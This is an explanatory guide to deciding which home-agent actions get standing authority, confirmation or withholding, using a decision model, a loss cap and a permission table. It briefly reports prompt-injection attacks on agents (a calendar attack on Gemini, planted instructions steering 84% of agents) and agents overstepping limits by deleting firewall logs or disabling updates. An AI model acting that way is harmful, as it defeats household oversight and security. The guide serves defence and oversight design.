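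This guidance and most of the standards it lists for further reading, from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are for organisations. But the Australian Signals Directorate's August advice also covers individuals. It says they should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. In its example, a user always lets Claude read their calendar but approves each invitation it sends. Always allowing calendar access would be a poor choice for an agent that also controls the windows, as the calendar attack on Gemini showed, so households have to consider combinations of permissions as well as each one separately.

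Many consumers seem to want to give AI agents some authority, but not full authority. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,072 US shoppers. About 8% were fully comfortable with AI completing purchases, and 20% were not comfortable at all. Nearly three-quarters wanted some restriction.

Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* asks whether shopping agents will serve their users or become sales funnels. Grading actions does not solve this problem, because a purchase that mainly benefits the seller can look ordinary in a confirmation prompt. Consumer Reports is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on agents that put the user's interests first.

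Grading actions is still the best basis for a household's rules, because it saves people's attention for the actions that could do serious harm. It also lets households use expiry dates and undo.

### A simple decision model

The following model is an illustration, not a finding from any study. It compares the average value of the three choices for one action, using five quantities:

- *b* is the benefit of having the agent do it instead of a person.
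- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss that remains after any refund, return or undo.
- *c* is the cost of answering a confirmation prompt, mostly in time and annoyance.
- *q* is the share of wrong actions that people refuse when asked.

The values are:

- Standing: *b* − *pL*
- Confirmed: *b* − *c* − (1 − *q*)*pL*
- Withheld: 0

The confirmed value minus the standing value is *qpL* − *c*. Asking is therefore better than standing authority when the average loss a prompt prevents, *qpL*, is greater than the cost of answering it, *c*. If the standing and confirmed values are both below zero, the household should withhold the action.

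The table uses *q* = 0.6, close to the share of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when they approved every action. Each prompt costs $0.05. The other values are assumptions.

| Action | *b* | *p* | *L* | Standing | Confirmed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a light | $0.10 | 1% | $0.50 | $0.095 | $0.048 | Standing |
| Making a purchase | $2 | 0.5% | $200 | $1.00 | $1.55 | Confirmed |
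| Erasing a device | $0.50 | 0.1% | $5,000 | −$4.50 | −$1.55 | Withheld |

A prompt about the light costs five cents and prevents less than a cent of loss, while a prompt about the purchase prevents 60 cents. Prompts also prevent most of the loss from erasing devices, but the mistakes that people approve still cost an average of $2 per erasure, four times the benefit of the erasure.

The next table shows how the best choice depends on *p* if the other values stay the same.

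| Action | Standing if *p* is | Confirmed if *p* is | Withheld if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a light | Below 17% | 17% to 25% | Above 25% |
| Making a purchase | Below 0.04% | 0.04% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
| Erasing a device | Below 0.002% | 0.002% to 0.02% | Above 0.02% |

The agent can control the light without asking, since asking would make sense only if it were wrong at least about one time in six. The choice for the purchase depends more on how reliable the agent is. A very reliable agent could buy without asking, but one that got more than about one purchase in 40 wrong should not buy at all.

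Changing *q* doesn't affect the choice for the light, because even a perfect prompt would cost more than it saved. Asking about the purchase is worthwhile if people catch more than 5% of the mistakes. For erasing the device, confirmation is better than withholding authority only if they catch more than 91%. Making a backup is more realistic than reaching that rate. If a backup reduced the unrecoverable loss from $5,000 to less than about $1,125, confirmation would become the better choice.

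### What the model leaves out

People catch fewer mistakes as prompts multiply. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and at that rate the purchase prompt would no longer be worth its cost. A prompt about a light therefore costs more than five cents if it makes someone less careful about the next purchase.

An automatic reviewer does not tire, but it would not make erasure worthwhile either. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. If a reviewer caught the same share of wrong erasures and were free, each erasure would still lose five cents on average.

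People also sometimes refuse actions they want. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action completed 94.1% of the actions their tasks required. For a $2 purchase, losing the other 6% or so adds about 12 cents to the cost of asking. Confirmation is still the better choice, but by a smaller margin.

The value of zero for withholding assumes that a person does the job instead. If nobody does, the result may be worse than zero. The LastPass attacker, for example, got in through a media server that nobody had updated.

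### A cap on total loss

The model treats actions one at a time, but a hijacked agent can use all its permissions at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a similar problem with 50 purchasing agents in a company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert made all the agents more likely to buy, every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

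A shared budget kept every run within the loss limit by counting the likely loss from each order before it went through. Another safeguard stopped the agents once actual losses reached the limit. With that safeguard, losses slightly exceeded the limit even when they were reported immediately, and reached 2.2 times the limit when reports were late. This is evidence against relying on alerts alone, although it comes from a simulation.

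Mohammadi also examined records of agents in public tests. On average, a single planted instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. A household with several agents should therefore not assume that they would fail one at a time.

A household can set its own cap by adding up the largest unrecoverable loss that each permission could cause before someone noticed:

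*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₙ ≤ *T*

Here each *M* is the largest loss from one permission, and *T* is the total loss the household could bear. A family that could bear a loss of $500 could give the agent a card with a $300 limit for household supplies and control of the heating, which might waste up to $60. Adding a card with a $200 limit for clothes would bring the total to $560, so the family should reduce one of the limits, even if it would accept each permission by itself. Purchases that need confirmation also count toward the total, because people approve some that they should refuse.

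The cap depends on accurate estimates of loss. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget failed in 32% of runs when it counted only half the likely loss from each order, so a family should estimate high. Some losses, such as a stranger learning that the house is empty, can't sensibly be priced, and a family should rule out the combinations of permissions that would allow them.

### A starting list for a household

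The table applies the method to an ordinary home. The choices are judgements, because nobody has measured *p* for home agents. The home system, bank or account provider should enforce these choices, rather than leaving them to the agent's written instructions.

| Area | Standing | Confirmed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Switch and dim | Change lights that a frail resident relies on | Change who can control them |
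| Heating | Set 15 to 21 degrees | Go outside that range for a few hours | Switch off frost protection |
| Cameras | Report that a camera is offline | Search footage for one stated purpose | Share or delete footage |
| Locks | Lock the door | Unlock it for an expected visitor | Add users or codes |
| Alarms | Report a low battery | Arm the burglar alarm | Disarm it or silence a smoke alarm |
| Software updates | Check for updates | Install the maker's update after a backup | Install other software or turn updates off |
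| Email | Draft replies, if the agent has no access to the home | Send a message | Open password resets or create forwarding rules |
| Purchases | Restock from approved shops within a budget | Use a new shop or start a subscription | Transfer money or buy gift cards |
| Password vaults | None | None; a person fills in the login | Open or export the vault |
| Account recovery | None | None | Reset passwords or change recovery details |
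| Device erasure | None | Lock a lost phone | Erase a device |

Camera searches also need the consent of the people in the footage.

Agents can have standing authority for some purchases because the unrecoverable loss is much less than $200. With the same *p* and *q* as before, asking is worth less than five cents if the loss is below about $17. A family might lose less than that if the agent buys the wrong shampoo from a supermarket that accepts returns.

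A home agent should be able to start the maker's update but not change other files. The six agencies describe an update agent that can write to almost any file on a company's computers. When someone asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both, deleting records that could reveal an attack. The agencies also warn that an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A device's own automatic updates avoid both problems, so a household may not need an agent to install updates.

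Households should withhold account recovery even from an agent that cannot read the accounts, because, as Parisel points out, the agent may still be able to give someone else access to them.

### When a door or valve cannot wait

A resident with little use of their hands might rely on an agent to unlock the door for carers. Answering a confirmation prompt on a phone may be slow and painful for this resident, although confirmation suits most people. If the household followed advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, the resident would depend on someone else to open the door.

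The model can represent this with different values. Suppose each opening is worth $20, one in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong one costs $2,000 on average. If answering a prompt costs the resident the equivalent of $5, standing authority is worth $18.00 per opening and confirmation $14.20. If the resident can answer by voice, at the equivalent of 50 cents, confirmation is worth $18.70. An easier prompt may therefore be better than none, provided the system can tell the resident's voice from a visitor's.

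A resident who can't use either kind of prompt has a good case for standing authority. The home system could limit that authority to one door and the carers' usual hours, and relock the door after a minute. An accessible switch connected directly to the lock would work without the agent. The resident also needs a way to get out in a fire without relying on the agent or the internet. Dollar values are a poor measure of being able to leave one's own home, so the resident's wishes should count for more than the calculation.

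Some actions can't wait for approval because damage is already happening. If a pipe bursts while everyone is at work, an agent that waits for approval may let the kitchen flood. Since an unnecessary closure usually causes only inconvenience, a household could give the agent standing permission to close the water valve but require confirmation to reopen it. Standing permission would be unsafe if the valve also supplied fire sprinklers.

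### When a good record justifies more authority

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and privileges, and to withdraw some of that authority after failures. A household can do the same, but it needs to know how much it can infer from an agent's good record.

If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent actions, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the model, the agent can have standing authority to switch a light if its error rate is below 17%, so 18 correct actions are enough. For a $200 purchase, the rate must be below about one in 2,400. Showing that would take about 7,200 purchases without a mistake, or 46 years at three a week. The family would do better to reduce the possible loss, for instance by choosing shops that accept returns.

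An agent's good record is also weak evidence that it will resist attacks, because it may never have faced one. A more capable AI model is not a sufficient reason to widen an agent's authority either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and describes the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With the same agent, a family can be an observer for the lights, an approver for purchases and the operator for erasing a phone.

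A few rules would let a household widen authority without losing control of it:

- Widen one permission at a time, and check the total loss cap first.
- Judge the agent by the log of what it did, not by how often people approved its requests.
- Give a new permission an end date before deciding whether to make it permanent.
- Start the record again after a change of AI model, a new tool or access to a new source of text.
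- Return to confirmation after one serious mistake, without waiting for a second.
- Let the agent suggest changes to its permissions, but never make them.

Households should withhold password vaults, account recovery and device erasure from an agent, however good its record is. With the values used earlier, an agent would need about 13,000 correct erasures in a row to justify letting it erase devices even with confirmation, which is more than any household could provide.
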